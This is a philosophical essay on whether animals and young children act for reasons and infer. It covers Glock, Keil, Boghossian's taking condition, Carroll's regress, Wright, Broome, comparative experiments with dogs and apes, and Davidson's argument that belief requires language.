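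In *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, Geert Keil criticises an earlier statement of this view. He observes that rain makes nobody fetch an umbrella unless they believe it is raining. Glock allows for this by saying that agents act in the light of facts as they see them, but Keil thinks this brings Glock close to Donald Davidson's theory, in which an agent's beliefs and desires make sense of her action. Keil also holds that a fact becomes a reason only when someone adopts it as one. Animals do not give each other reasons or ask for them, so in his view they cannot represent anything as counting for or against an action, and the facts make sense of their behaviour only for a human observer.

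Keil uses "reason" in an unusually demanding way. On Scanlon's definition, the thinness of the ice counts against walking on it even before anyone has noticed. Glock also replies to those who say that acting in the light of a reason requires reflecting on it. He argues that nobody could learn to reflect on her reasons unless she already had some. This seems right for creatures that come to reflect, but it does not show that creatures that never reflect have reasons too.

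Glock's last step also has a gap. When the black spot is a fly, the fly's presence is a fact that favours snapping, and the frog detects it. If detecting such a fact were enough, the frog would be acting for a reason. Glock can exclude the frog only by going back to his first step, so his case depends on flexibility almost as much as Hurley's does. Niederl thinks Glock concedes too much to his opponents, and argues that some animals have the concept of a reason by Glock's own criteria for having a concept.

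Some of this dispute may be about words. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes infants, dogs and rats as "responsive to reasons, but never knowingly", and reserves "actions done for reasons" for agents who are aware of their reasons. He points out that adults act in both ways. For example, a woman who sees the last bus leaving may start to run without considering whether she is trying to reach it in time or hoping the driver will see her and wait.

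One of these may still be the reason why she runs, and philosophers disagree about what would make it the reason. Some say it depends on the content of her state of mind. Others, including Millikan, say it depends on the function of the action, which depends on why running for buses has worked in the past. Butterfill thinks each account is correct for some actions. If so, Glock and Keil can agree about much of what a dog does but disagree about whether to call it acting for a reason.

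### Deviant causal chains and competence

Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause him to let go, but he does not do it for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

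Such cases are a problem for any simple causal account, on which acting for a reason is just behaviour caused by the right beliefs and desires. One could add that they must cause it "in the right way", but would then have to explain which way that is. Hurley notes that requiring more sophisticated thoughts does not help, because a creature with concepts has to meet the same demand. Davidson's climber, for example, has all the concepts he needs and could explain what counted in favour of letting go.

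The same thing can happen with beliefs. *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (Melis, 2026) adapts an example from Errol Lord about Sam, who hates Real Madrid. Sam learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. Her premise supports her conclusion because the two teams were playing each other that day, but she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything.

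Lord and Kurt Sylvan explain the right way in terms of competence. On their accounts, to respond to a fact as a reason is to manifest a reliable disposition to do what facts of that sort favour. For example, a glass that breaks when it hits the floor manifests its fragility. If someone hears it land unbroken and smashes it with a hammer, the fall has led to its breaking, but not because of how the glass responds to falls. Similarly, the climber's hands would have shaken just as much if letting go had been a terrible idea for him, and Sam would have believed that Real Madrid had lost whatever she had heard.

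Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, use Sylvan's version to explain how someone might treat a fact as favouring an action without thinking about favouring. She does so if she is competently attracted, given the facts, to doing what they favour. On this account, animals can have this capacity, but it raises the question of whether thermostats can too, since they reliably turn on the heating when a room is cold. A defender can answer that a cold room favours heating only for those who care about being warm, and a thermostat does not care about anything. Melis gives a different answer, at least for belief. He holds that a disposition is rational if it serves the goal of representing the world accurately and coherently, and that a creature can have this goal without being able to think about it.

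The frog's snap is reliable in a pond full of flies, but the frog would snap just as readily if the spot were inedible, so its snapping does not track whether snapping is a good idea. The rat's approach has the same defect, but its lever pressing mostly does not. However, whether the frog counts as competent depends on which circumstances one considers, because it looks competent wherever most black spots are flies. Competence accounts therefore need a principled way to choose the circumstances. They must also allow for honest mistakes, since people sometimes reason from premises that turn out not to support their conclusions. Melis therefore requires only that the premises reasonably support the conclusion, as far as the thinker can tell, and that she would give up the conclusion if she lost a premise and had no other grounds for it.

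### Alvarez's challenge

Maria Alvarez (2022) doubts that any of this shows animals responding to reasons as reasons. According to Niederl and Virányi, she thinks doing so requires "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", which is thinking about what one ought to do or what would be good. She also argues that nothing about an animal's behaviour seems to show whether it responds only to a fact or to the fact as favouring an action. When a dog comes in from the rain, the rain is a reason to come in and also explains why the dog came in. It is hard to say what the dog would have done differently if it had merely reacted to getting wet.

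Glock can reply that animals act for reasons even if they respond only to the facts. Someone who accepts a competence account can instead explain how responding to a reason would differ from responding only to the facts. For example, the rat presses the lever less when pressing stops producing food, even though the lever and the rat's hunger stay the same. It seems to be tracking whether its situation favours pressing.

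Alvarez could answer that the rat has only noticed another fact, that pressing no longer works. But a fact stops favouring an action only when something else changes, so this answer would rule out behavioural evidence in every case, including for adults who say nothing. Adults can explain themselves if asked, and Alvarez may think this ability is what matters. Even so, Niederl and Virányi note that Paul Boghossian, who requires thinkers to take their premises to support their conclusions, admits that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring when responding to reasons. If adults can treat a fact as a reason without an explicit thought, it is harder to insist that animals must have one.

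Melis and Monsó answer the challenge directly by arguing that some animals respond to evidence that a source is unreliable. Niederl and Virányi doubt the experiments behind this and propose a different one. An animal would choose between a transparent tunnel and an opaque one, both leading to food. The opaque tunnel is the better choice only if a competitor is watching. Researchers would teach the animal about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, then see which tunnel it chose the first time all three came together. A correct first choice would be hard to explain by association, because the animal would never have encountered the combination before, though a sceptic could still say that it had responded to one complicated fact.

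### Chrysippus's dog

According to Sextus Empiricus, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that philosophers have argued about since antiquity. The dog followed its quarry to a place where the road split into three. It sniffed at the first two roads, found no scent, and ran down the third without stopping to sniff. It seemed to have reasoned that its quarry took one of the three roads, but not the first or the second, and therefore took the third. Logicians call this pattern disjunctive syllogism. The Stoics generally denied that animals have reason, so the dog was an awkward example for them.

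Michael Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus's Dog as a Case Study in Non-Linguistic Cognition*, proposed an explanation in which the dog uses no logic. On this account, the dog has a mental map of the crossroads and assigns a probability to each place its quarry might be. When it finds no scent, these probabilities change in accordance with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A map can show where things are without symbols for "or" and "not".

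Suppose that the three roads are equally likely at first, and that the dog detects a scent nine times out of ten where there is one and never where there is none. If the quarry took the first or second road, the dog had a one in ten chance of smelling nothing on both. If it took the third, the dog was certain to smell nothing on the other two. The odds are now 1 to 1 to 10, so the probability of the third road has risen from 33% to 83%, and the dog may as well take it without sniffing. If the dog detected only half the scents that were present, the odds would be 1 to 1 to 2. The third road would then have a probability of only 50%, and it would be worth stopping to sniff it.

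José Luis Bermúdez has suggested another way the animal could do without full logic, by representing pairs of contraries such as presence and absence. In all of these explanations, the dog's choice depends on its evidence. If it had smelled the quarry on the second road, it would have gone that way. So even if Rescorla is right and the dog uses no logic, it could still have run down the third road because it found no scent on the others. The calculations Rescorla attributes to the dog may take place entirely at the subpersonal level, like the muscle contractions of someone catching a ball.

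Real dogs have done less well. Watson and colleagues (2001) let 19 dogs and 24 children aged four to six search for an object that had disappeared behind one of three screens. After finding nothing behind the first two, the children tended to go faster to the third, as if more confident, while the dogs tended to slow down. We would expect the dogs to slow down if each failure had weakened an association between screens and rewards, but their slowing doesn't fit the syllogism or Rescorla's probabilities very well. However, speed is only a rough measure of confidence, and the dogs were not following a scent.

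### Apes and cups

Josep Call (2004) tested a simpler version of the dog's problem on 30 great apes: 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. As Melis describes the procedure, the experimenter showed the ape two empty cups and put a screen in front of them. The ape saw food go behind the screen but could not see which cup it went into. The experimenter then removed the screen, showed the ape that one cup was empty and let it choose. As a group, the apes chose the other cup more often than they would have by chance.

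In another version, the apes could only hear the cups. A cup with food rattled when Call shook it, and an empty one was silent. The apes tended to choose correctly even when he shook only the empty cup and they had neither seen nor heard the food. In control tests, they did not simply prefer noisy cups or avoid any cup that moved silently, and they did not appear to have learned the meaning of the sounds during the study. Comparative psychologists regard success on the first trials as a sign of inference, because associations usually build up gradually.

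In 2006, Call tested a simpler explanation of the visual version, that the apes just avoid any cup they have seen to be empty. David and Ann Premack had devised the procedure. Thirty apes saw a piece of banana and a grape go under separate containers. The experimenter then took out one of the foods and showed it to them, without letting them see inside the container. The apes tended to choose the container that still had food in it, even though they had not seen an empty one to avoid. They chose at random when a plastic chip or another piece of food merely indicated which item was gone. An ape that had learned to use the displayed object as a signal should have been able to use these signals too.

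Even if the apes were making an inference, it may not have been deductive. Susan Carey and her colleagues suggest that a subject may just imagine the food in one cup and, if that cup turns out to be empty, guess again and try the other, without ever having understood that the food must be in one or the other. Such an ape would be doing roughly what the toddler does when she finds the red box empty. It would have given up a guess because of evidence against it, which is enough to count as responding to a reason on Hurley's and Glock's accounts.

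Engelmann and colleagues (2023) tested whether chimpanzees understand more than this. First they repeated the two-cup task with 16 chimpanzees. The animals chose correctly in 95% of trials, and 14 individually scored well above chance. Then the researchers used three cups and two pieces of apple, hiding one piece behind a screen that covered cup A and the other behind a screen that covered cups B and C. Cup A was therefore certain to contain apple, while B and C each had a 50% chance. The chimpanzees chose A only 51% of the time. The researchers concluded that the animals had not understood that one cup had to contain food, and they doubted that chimpanzees solve even the two-cup task by logical thought.

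Melis thinks this conclusion goes too far. The chimpanzee can rule out a cup in the two-cup task, but in the three-cup task any cup might contain apple, so it has to compare their chances. Other experiments suggest that apes sometimes struggle to tell a certainty from a 50% chance, so the harder task may have tested their grasp of probability. The chimpanzees could also have hesitated or made mistakes while reasoning deductively. People can be unsure of a long mathematical proof, and they can be almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow without deducing it. Students who fail a difficult logic quiz may still be able to make simple deductions.

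Melis also questions setting chance at 50% when there were three cups. A chimpanzee that picked a cup at random would choose A a third of the time, but one that first picked a side at random would choose it half the time, so we can't tell from the overall score how the animals were choosing. A few individuals chose A in about 75% of trials, and Melis recommends studying such animals more closely. He does not claim that chimpanzees reason deductively. The two-cup task cannot establish that either, because an ape could pass it by guessing and then guessing again.

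People's deductions are uneven too. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right cards are D and 7, but Hurley reports that 90 to 95% of people chose wrongly. In a later experiment, most people chose correctly when the rule was of a familiar kind, that a sealed letter must have a 50-lire stamp. The change of subject should have made no difference if they had been reasoning purely from the rule's logical form. Melis concludes that most of what people call deductive reasoning in everyday life does not depend on logical form alone, so it would be odd to require a chimpanzee to reason that way.

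## Must a thinker judge that her premises support her conclusion?

Burge allows that small children and animals reason "blind", without thinking of their reasons as reasons. Other philosophers hold that to infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. If they are right, even the simplest inference includes an evaluation, and nobody can reason without doing some critical reasoning.

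Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, calls this requirement the taking condition. In his main example, he wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. The inference is quick and nearly effortless, but he regards it as something he does, unlike the processing in his visual system.

An inference requires more than earlier beliefs causing a later one. Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The first thought leads to the second because of what it is about, but the man isn't concluding from his own enjoyment that other people suffer. Boghossian's explanation is that the man doesn't take the first thought to support the second. He credits this idea to the logician Gottlob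 Frege. A lack of actual support wouldn't explain why the man isn't inferring, because people who reason badly are still reasoning.

The condition might also explain why people are answerable for their conclusions. We criticise people for jumping to conclusions, but we don't hold them directly responsible for poor digestion, because they don't control it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, argues that such criticism makes sense only if inferring is an action the thinker performs to find out what she has reason to believe. He therefore denies that animals and computers make inferences in this sense, and says that if a computer's "inferences" go wrong, we blame its designers, builders or users.

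Boghossian adds two arguments from mathematics. The first is that a scientist will not mind being told that her evidence makes her conclusion likely but does not guarantee it, while a mathematician will mind very much, so they seem to differ in how they take their premises to support their conclusions. The second is that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but if someone claimed to have inferred it directly from them, we would doubt that she had made an inference at all. He thinks this is because no ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof.

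These two arguments are weaker than the first. The mathematician example shows only that some reasoners have views about how their premises support their conclusions. People may fail to leap from the axioms to Fermat's theorem simply because nothing in their minds would cause them to. Boghossian points out that someone could design a creature that made the leap automatically, and such a creature would not seem to be reasoning well. But a critic can agree that good reasoning takes more than a valid argument without agreeing that what more it takes is a judgement about support.

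G. E. Moore noticed that it would be odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". It would be similarly odd to say "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are". *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that a theory of inference should explain this second oddity, and that this is a better test than the taking condition. Boghossian thinks the taking condition explains it well. However, only someone who can wonder whether her premises support her conclusion could think something like this, so the oddity tells us little about a toddler who cannot.

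### Carroll's regress

If taking premises to support a conclusion means having a belief about premises and conclusions, many children may be unable to infer anything. Boghossian describes two boys, Luke and Drew, playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another.

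A simpler belief might do, namely that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true as well. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed in 1895 what happens if we treat this belief as something the thinker reasons from. He used an argument about triangles from Euclid, but the rain will do as well:

(1) It rained last night. (P)

(2) If it rained last night, the streets are wet. (If P, then Q)

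(Q) So the streets are wet.

Suppose a woman accepts (1) and (2) but has not yet concluded (Q). We might think that she still has to judge that these premises support (Q), and so we add that judgement to her premises:

(3) If (1) and (2) are true, the streets are wet.

She accepts (3). She now has three premises instead of two, and she still has to get from them to (Q). If she could not draw a conclusion from two premises without judging that they supported it, she cannot draw one from three without a similar judgement:

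(4) If (1), (2) and (3) are true, the streets are wet.

She accepts (4), and now needs (5). In Carroll's story, the Tortoise grants every new premise and Achilles writes it in his notebook. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached about a thousand, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Even if the woman could accept infinitely many premises at once, she would still not have concluded that the streets are wet. Each added premise gives her more to infer from, but all she had left to do was draw the inference. The original argument was already valid, so she was not missing any information. At some point, a thinker has to move from what she accepts to a conclusion without relying on a further premise about that move.

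Boghossian agrees, and so denies that taking is a premise. In Boghossian (2016), *Reasoning and Reflection*, a reply to Hilary Kornblith, he suggests that a belief about support could instead be a background condition of the inference, just as oxygen has to be present for a match to burn but isn't what lights it. Similarly, the woman might have to believe that the rain supports her conclusion, but infer the conclusion only from the rain and the conditional.

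Carroll's dialogue doesn't rule this out, but Boghossian himself had raised two difficulties for it in 2012. First, a premise differs from a background belief because the thinker bases her conclusion on the premise, and a theory of inference has to explain what basing is. Second, he could not see how the background belief would help justify the conclusion unless the thinker inferred something from it. An intuition, in which it merely strikes her that the conclusion must be true, seemed to him to avoid the first difficulty but not the second. By 2018 he had come to think that the most basic takings do come from intuitions.

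### Following a rule

On Boghossian's preferred account, a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion by following a rule. He imagines someone whose rule is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. When she follows the rule, she treats the arrival of a message as a reason to reply. In the same way, someone who follows modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P, then Q" to Q, would treat her premises as supporting her conclusion. The account also explains how people can reason about things they know almost nothing about. A person may have no idea what a Malament-Hogarth space-time is, but if she accepts that such space-times have no Cauchy surface and that a certain space-time is one of them, she can confidently conclude that it has none.

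However, following a rule seems to involve inference. The woman with the email rule has to know what it requires, notice that a message needs an answer, and conclude that she must answer it now. Wright (2013) points out in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* that if all inference is rule-following and all rule-following involves inference, then a person must make another inference before she can make any given one, and so she can never make any. Wright adds that supposing all this happens unconsciously does not help, because a brain can't complete an infinite series of steps either.

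Boghossian rejects one way out, which is to say that following modus ponens is just being disposed to conclude Q from P and "if P then Q". He thinks people have this disposition because they follow the rule, and a disposition cannot explain itself. In 2012 he decided that rule-following might be a basic notion that nobody can analyse. In 2018 he took up a related worry, that a thinker who takes her premises to support her conclusion would need a further inference to reach it. He answered with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her general intention controls her strokes without her inferring anything from it.

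The tennis player does show that a general state of mind can guide someone without an inference. But if her intention can rationally guide her stroke without her judging that it supports the stroke, then a rational transition does not always need such a judgement. Wright had already argued that any version of the taking condition that escapes the regress must allow some transitions of this kind. He says that once we allow them, we no longer have a good reason to deny that an inference can also be rational without such a judgement.

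### Broome and Pettit on linking beliefs

The philosopher Philip Pettit also thinks that reasoning requires attitudes about propositions themselves, such as the belief that one proposition follows from another. He calls these metapropositional attitudes. He imagines a robot that lacks them and therefore cannot ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what it believes, so he thinks it cannot reason.

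Broome (2016), in *Responses*, partly agrees. He accepts that anyone who reasons from beliefs to a further belief has a "linking belief", which is a belief that the premises imply the conclusion. But he denies that having this belief makes what she does reasoning. He compares this to the right to vote. Being human is essential to having that right, and humans are bipeds, but having two legs doesn't give anyone the right to vote.

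According to Broome, a process counts as reasoning because the thinker exercises a disposition to reach a new belief by following a rule in working on the contents of her premises. We can describe a thinker with this disposition as implicitly believing that her premises imply her conclusion, but Broome does not insist on this. The disposition is not another premise, so Carroll's regress does not begin.

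Broome's best argument against Pettit concerns practical reasoning. Suppose someone intends to raise money for famine relief, believes that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it, and so comes to intend to run one. The linking belief would be that if she raises the money, and a marathon is the best way of raising it, then she will run a marathon. This belief could just as well lead her to predict that she will run as to intend to run, so it cannot be what controls her reasoning. Her linking belief might instead be that rationality requires her to intend the best means to her ends, but Broome says that children reason about means and ends before they have the concepts of rationality and intention.

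Broome's account of inference retains some evaluation. To distinguish following a rule from merely behaving as the rule requires, he says that a person who follows a rule reaches an answer that "seems right" to her. This involves recognising that her answer might be wrong and that it would make sense to check. His example is someone who adds up a long column of numbers and then adds it up again in case she has made a mistake. The right answer by her own rule is the one she would reach most often if she kept repeating the sum.

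Broome thus replaces a judgement about the premises with an attitude to the conclusion. A toddler who finds one box empty and looks in the other may not have this attitude either, since she may never think of her conclusion as something she could check. Broome can leave her out without saying what she is doing instead, because he is explaining only what he calls active reasoning. Boghossian objects that dispositions cause people to reach conclusions without guiding them. Broome replies that in a causal world, only our circumstances and dispositions could explain what we do.

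### Wright's simple proposal

Wright rejects the taking condition altogether. On his Simple Proposal, a thinker infers a conclusion from some premises if she accepts the premises and comes to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them. She need not have any view about whether the premises support the conclusion.

Wright defends this by comparing inference with action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and her belief fully explain why she went. We don't need to add that she recognized them as giving her a good reason to go. A child or a smart dog, Wright says, can act for reasons in this way without having the concept of a reason.

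The woman also complies with a general norm, to do what you believe will satisfy your desires unless you have an overriding reason not to. This differs from following a rule to answer emails promptly, which someone could intend to follow and nearly always break. If a person nearly always failed to act on her supposed beliefs and desires, though free to do so, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them. Wright thinks that basic rules of inference are like this norm, so that complying with them is part of having beliefs. If so, Achilles could instead have told the Tortoise that a creature that never drew a conclusion from a conditional and its first half would probably not accept conditionals at all, even if it readily said that it did.

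Wright admits that the comparison does not cover bad reasoning. Some people regularly infer from the lack of rain that the streets are dry, forgetting that someone may have washed them. A readiness to make this mistake is not part of having beliefs, yet those who make it are inferring. He also has no account of what it is to accept something for one reason rather than another, and his whole proposal depends on that notion. The competence accounts of Lord, Sylvan and Melis would help, since they are meant to explain the notion without requiring the thinker to judge that her premises support her conclusion.

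Other critics reject the condition because it excludes too much. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they get by inference, though he does not claim that it is incoherent. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. For example, a customer might conclude that a shopkeeper is in a bad mood without knowing which of his gestures she was responding to.

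### Inference in the structure of the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, explain in more detail how a mind could infer without judging that its premises support its conclusions. They suppose that thoughts have parts and a structure, as sentences do, and that some logical rules are built into the mind's architecture. When someone has a thought of the form P and another of the form "if P, then Q", her mind produces the thought Q unless something like a memory limit or an injury interferes. Her mind conforms to modus ponens but need not represent it, so the rule never becomes another premise. They call these steps bare inferential transitions.

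Such transitions differ from associations in what can change them. If you learn that bananas are really red, you will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But suppose an experiment has led you to associate the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode. Learning that the two are unrelated will not break the association. You would have to keep encountering one without the other. This difference gives us another way to distinguish Boghossian's depressed man from someone who is reasoning, without requiring either of them to judge whether premises support a conclusion.

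Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). People saw a sentence of the form "if P, then Q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then showed them P for only 50 milliseconds, with other images before and after it so that they were not aware of seeing it. This made them quicker to process Q. Flashing Q did not make them quicker to process P, as one would expect if their minds were applying modus ponens. The sentence might instead have created an association running only from P to Q, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that associations normally run in both directions, which makes this less likely. Even so, processing Q more quickly falls short of believing it.

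In another study they describe, Handley and colleagues (2011) asked people to judge either whether a conclusion followed from its premises or whether it was believable. Judgements about logic were faster and more accurate. When validity and believability conflicted, as when a valid argument had the conclusion that a feather is heavy, this interfered with judgements about believability but hardly affected those about logic. This suggests that people work out simple logical consequences automatically, even when they are trying to answer another question.

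Boghossian would object that automatic processes of this sort are not things a person does. He makes this objection to Kornblith, who counts transitions between representations as reasoning if they depend on what the representations are about. Kornblith's example is the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest. If the same person walks past every day without disturbing the nest, the plover stops pretending for her but starts again when a stranger comes. Boghossian thinks the plover may just have a more complicated wired-in rule than a frog does. He points out that the brain also responds to information about carbon dioxide in the blood by making us breathe faster, which nobody calls reasoning.

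Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that Kornblith's definition is too broad, and would exclude breathing because it does not depend on the logical structure of thoughts. They leave open whether the person or only part of her mind follows the built-in rules. To explain what more might be involved in taking premises to support a conclusion, they imagine a logician who believes that modus ponens is invalid. She still infers Q from P and "if P, then Q", but she would not endorse the step, whereas most people would be disposed to think "P, therefore Q". In this fuller sense, most people take their premises to support their conclusions and the logician does not. Since she still makes the inference, making it does not require endorsing it.

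Boghossian answers that in quick inferences, the thinker tacitly takes her premises to support her conclusion. People learning to operate a lift or a phone think about the instructions at first, but later they press the right buttons while thinking of something else. He says that the instructions still guide them, and that some rules may tacitly guide people who have never thought about them. He conjectures that children acquire some notion of one thing following from another at around three or four, when they learn to distinguish how things look from how they are.

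This makes it hard to see what the disagreement is about. If tacit taking requires a grasp of what follows from what, then the toddler, who is too young to have it, probably does not infer anything. If it requires only that a rule guides her thinking, then Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can say that a built-in rule already does this. Everyone who infers would then meet the taking condition, but meeting it would no longer be a form of evaluation. Boghossian needs a requirement between these two, and his examples don't clearly provide one, because people who operate lifts once thought about the instructions and could do so again. He says that a person reasoning critically makes fully explicit inferences, which he treats as an ideal that everyday reasoning only approximates.

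### Deliberation and reflection

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use a similar argument against the view, held by some philosophers, that people act for reasons because they have deliberated about what to think or do. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons. If they could do something for a reason only by first deliberating about it, they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and could never start. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. They think that we will find these processes everywhere once we recognise them, and that deliberation is a valuable tool that relies on them.

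An example from Kornblith's *Our Rational Nature* (2019) illustrates the point, although he uses it for a related purpose. While walking across campus, he wonders what to teach in his seminar next term. Three topics come to mind, and he rejects one, philosophical methodology, because a colleague taught it recently. Most of the many other topics he could have taught would have been bad choices. He did not deliberate about which topics to consider, yet it can't have been luck that the ones he thought of were good candidates. So even this deliberate choice depended on a sensitivity to reasons that was not itself deliberation.

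Suppose that a person reasons from one belief to another only if she also believes that the first is a reason for the second. This extra belief must play some role in her reaching the conclusion, because she could hold it and still ignore the reason. But if she has to reason from it, then by the same requirement she needs a further belief, that the extra belief is itself a reason for her conclusion, and so on without end. Kornblith's own regress argument is a similar one about reflection. If a belief were rational only when its owner had reflected on it, and her reflections had to be rational too, she would have to reflect on those as well.

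Boghossian's reply about background conditions applies here too, since a belief can make a difference without being something one reasons from. Kornblith therefore also argues that the extra beliefs are often idle. He borrows from Gilbert Harman the case of a man who sees a candle in a mirror and believes that it is in front of him. Harman supposed that the man infers this partly from a belief that things are normally as they look. But young children and animals make the same mistake without having the concept of how things look, so something else must produce the belief in them. Kornblith thinks the same process probably produces it in adults, even if they would mention the connection between appearance and reality when asked to justify themselves. This is likely for seeing candles, but less so for a juror weighing testimony, who may reach a verdict that no child could reach. (Kornblith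 has separate evidence that reflection is unreliable, which does not depend on the regress.)

Each of these regresses arises because a requirement also applies to whatever is meant to satisfy it. If every inference needs a prior inference, or every response to a reason needs a prior act of reflection that is itself a response to a reason, then nobody ever infers anything or responds to a reason. Since people do both, they must sometimes do so without actually making a judgement of this kind first.

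A philosopher can accept the regress arguments and still hold that a creature can reason only if it is able to judge whether its premises support its conclusion. Requiring this ability starts no regress, because an ability the thinker is not using adds no step to her reasoning. The juror who relied on two witnesses, for example, could have asked at any time whether their testimony supported her verdict, but she did not have to ask in order to reach it.

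It is harder to see how the ability to make this judgment could be what connects a thinker's premises to her conclusion. Boghossian considered the proposal that a thinker infers if her premises cause her conclusion and she would cite them if asked why she believed it. He objected that her answer may be good evidence of what her reasons were, but can't make them her reasons. Arpaly and Schroeder extend their argument to merely possible deliberation. If a response were a response to a reason only because the person could have deliberated about it, they argue, we would still have to explain what made that possible deliberation a response to reasons. A philosopher who requires the ability must therefore explain why reasoning depends on it, when a toddler who lacks it might form a new belief after finding a box empty in the same way as an adult who doesn't stop to think.

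## Does having beliefs require being able to question them?

The toddler can stop believing that the toy is in the box without asking whether her evidence is good, but only if she has beliefs at all. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can believe anything without having the concept of belief. If he was right, every believer can at least wonder whether one of her beliefs is false. Other philosophers hold that a believer must be able to change her beliefs in response to evidence, which may be a much weaker requirement. Comparative psychologists rarely worry about either requirement. According to Melis and Monsó, they assume that animals have beliefs, and nobody has tested this experimentally.

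### Malcolm's dog

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson retells a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple instead. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm concluded that dogs think.

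Davidson asked what the dog is supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? With people, the choice of description matters. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. We could ask her what she believes, but nothing the dog does seems to settle which description is right.

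Davidson also thought that having one belief requires having many related ones. To believe something about a tree, a creature would need many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. He did not think there was a fixed list of required beliefs, but he thought that without a good number of them there would be no reason to say that the creature's belief was about a tree.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that the first point would not show that belief requires language. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have beliefs, unless only language can have definite content. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. And if thought does need something like sentences, they might belong to an inner code. Jerry Fodor held that creatures could think in such a code without speaking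 or understanding any public language.

The argument that a belief requires a web of related beliefs is harder to dismiss. The dog presumably knows that cats can climb trees and that it can't, but it knows nothing about photosynthesis. This may show only that English lacks a word for what the dog has in mind. Melis and Monsó allow that an animal's concepts may differ from the ones people use to describe its thoughts. Two people can also both have beliefs about trees even if those beliefs differ.

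### The concept of belief

Davidson believed that only a speaker's behaviour is complex enough to reveal a web of beliefs, but he also argued more directly that belief requires language. Roskies reconstructs this argument from "Rational Animals" and the earlier "Thought and Talk" (1975). It concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case.

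(1) Any creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.

(2) Any creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.

(3) Any creature with the concept of belief has language.

So any creature with propositional attitudes has language.

In support of (2), "Thought and Talk" holds that to believe something, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, and so must grasp the difference between truth and error. In support of (3), Davidson argued that creatures come to grasp this difference only by interpreting each other's speech. If two people discuss an animal, and one calls it a cat and the other a fox, each has a reason to think she could be wrong about it. He later called this process triangulation.

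If premise (2) is true, having beliefs requires being able to question them, because anyone with the concept of belief could think "perhaps I am wrong about the cat". Burge's critical reasoning requires more, since someone could suspect that a belief was false without thinking about the reasons for it. But the step from having beliefs to reasoning critically would be much smaller than it seems to be for the toddler.

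Roskies objects that (2) and (3) look true together only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them. In developmental psychology, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test. In a typical version, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room. Another person then moves the object, and the child passes if she expects the first person to look in the original place. Most children start to pass at around four, but children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If having the concept of belief requires passing the test, (2) is false of these younger children.

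Some psychologists think the standard test underestimates young children. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used a test that required no speech, and their results suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they do, (3) is false. Roskies admits that these infants may have only a forerunner of the concept. In that case (3) could still be true, but (2) would again be false of the two-year-old who tells her parents what she thinks.

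Davidson probably meant something weaker. He often wrote of a concept of objective truth, which Roskies interprets as an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Every believer more plausibly has this understanding, but it less plausibly depends on language, since two creatures could attend to the same object by acting on it together without speaking. Roskies also finds triangulation circular, because a creature must recognise its partner as part of an external world before the partner can help it form the idea of one.

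### Surprise

Davidson's argument from surprise is his clearest defence of (2). Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty. According to Davidson, he can be surprised only if he is aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and this awareness is a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed that a creature must be capable of this kind of surprise to have enough beliefs to count as having any, not that every change of mind is surprising.

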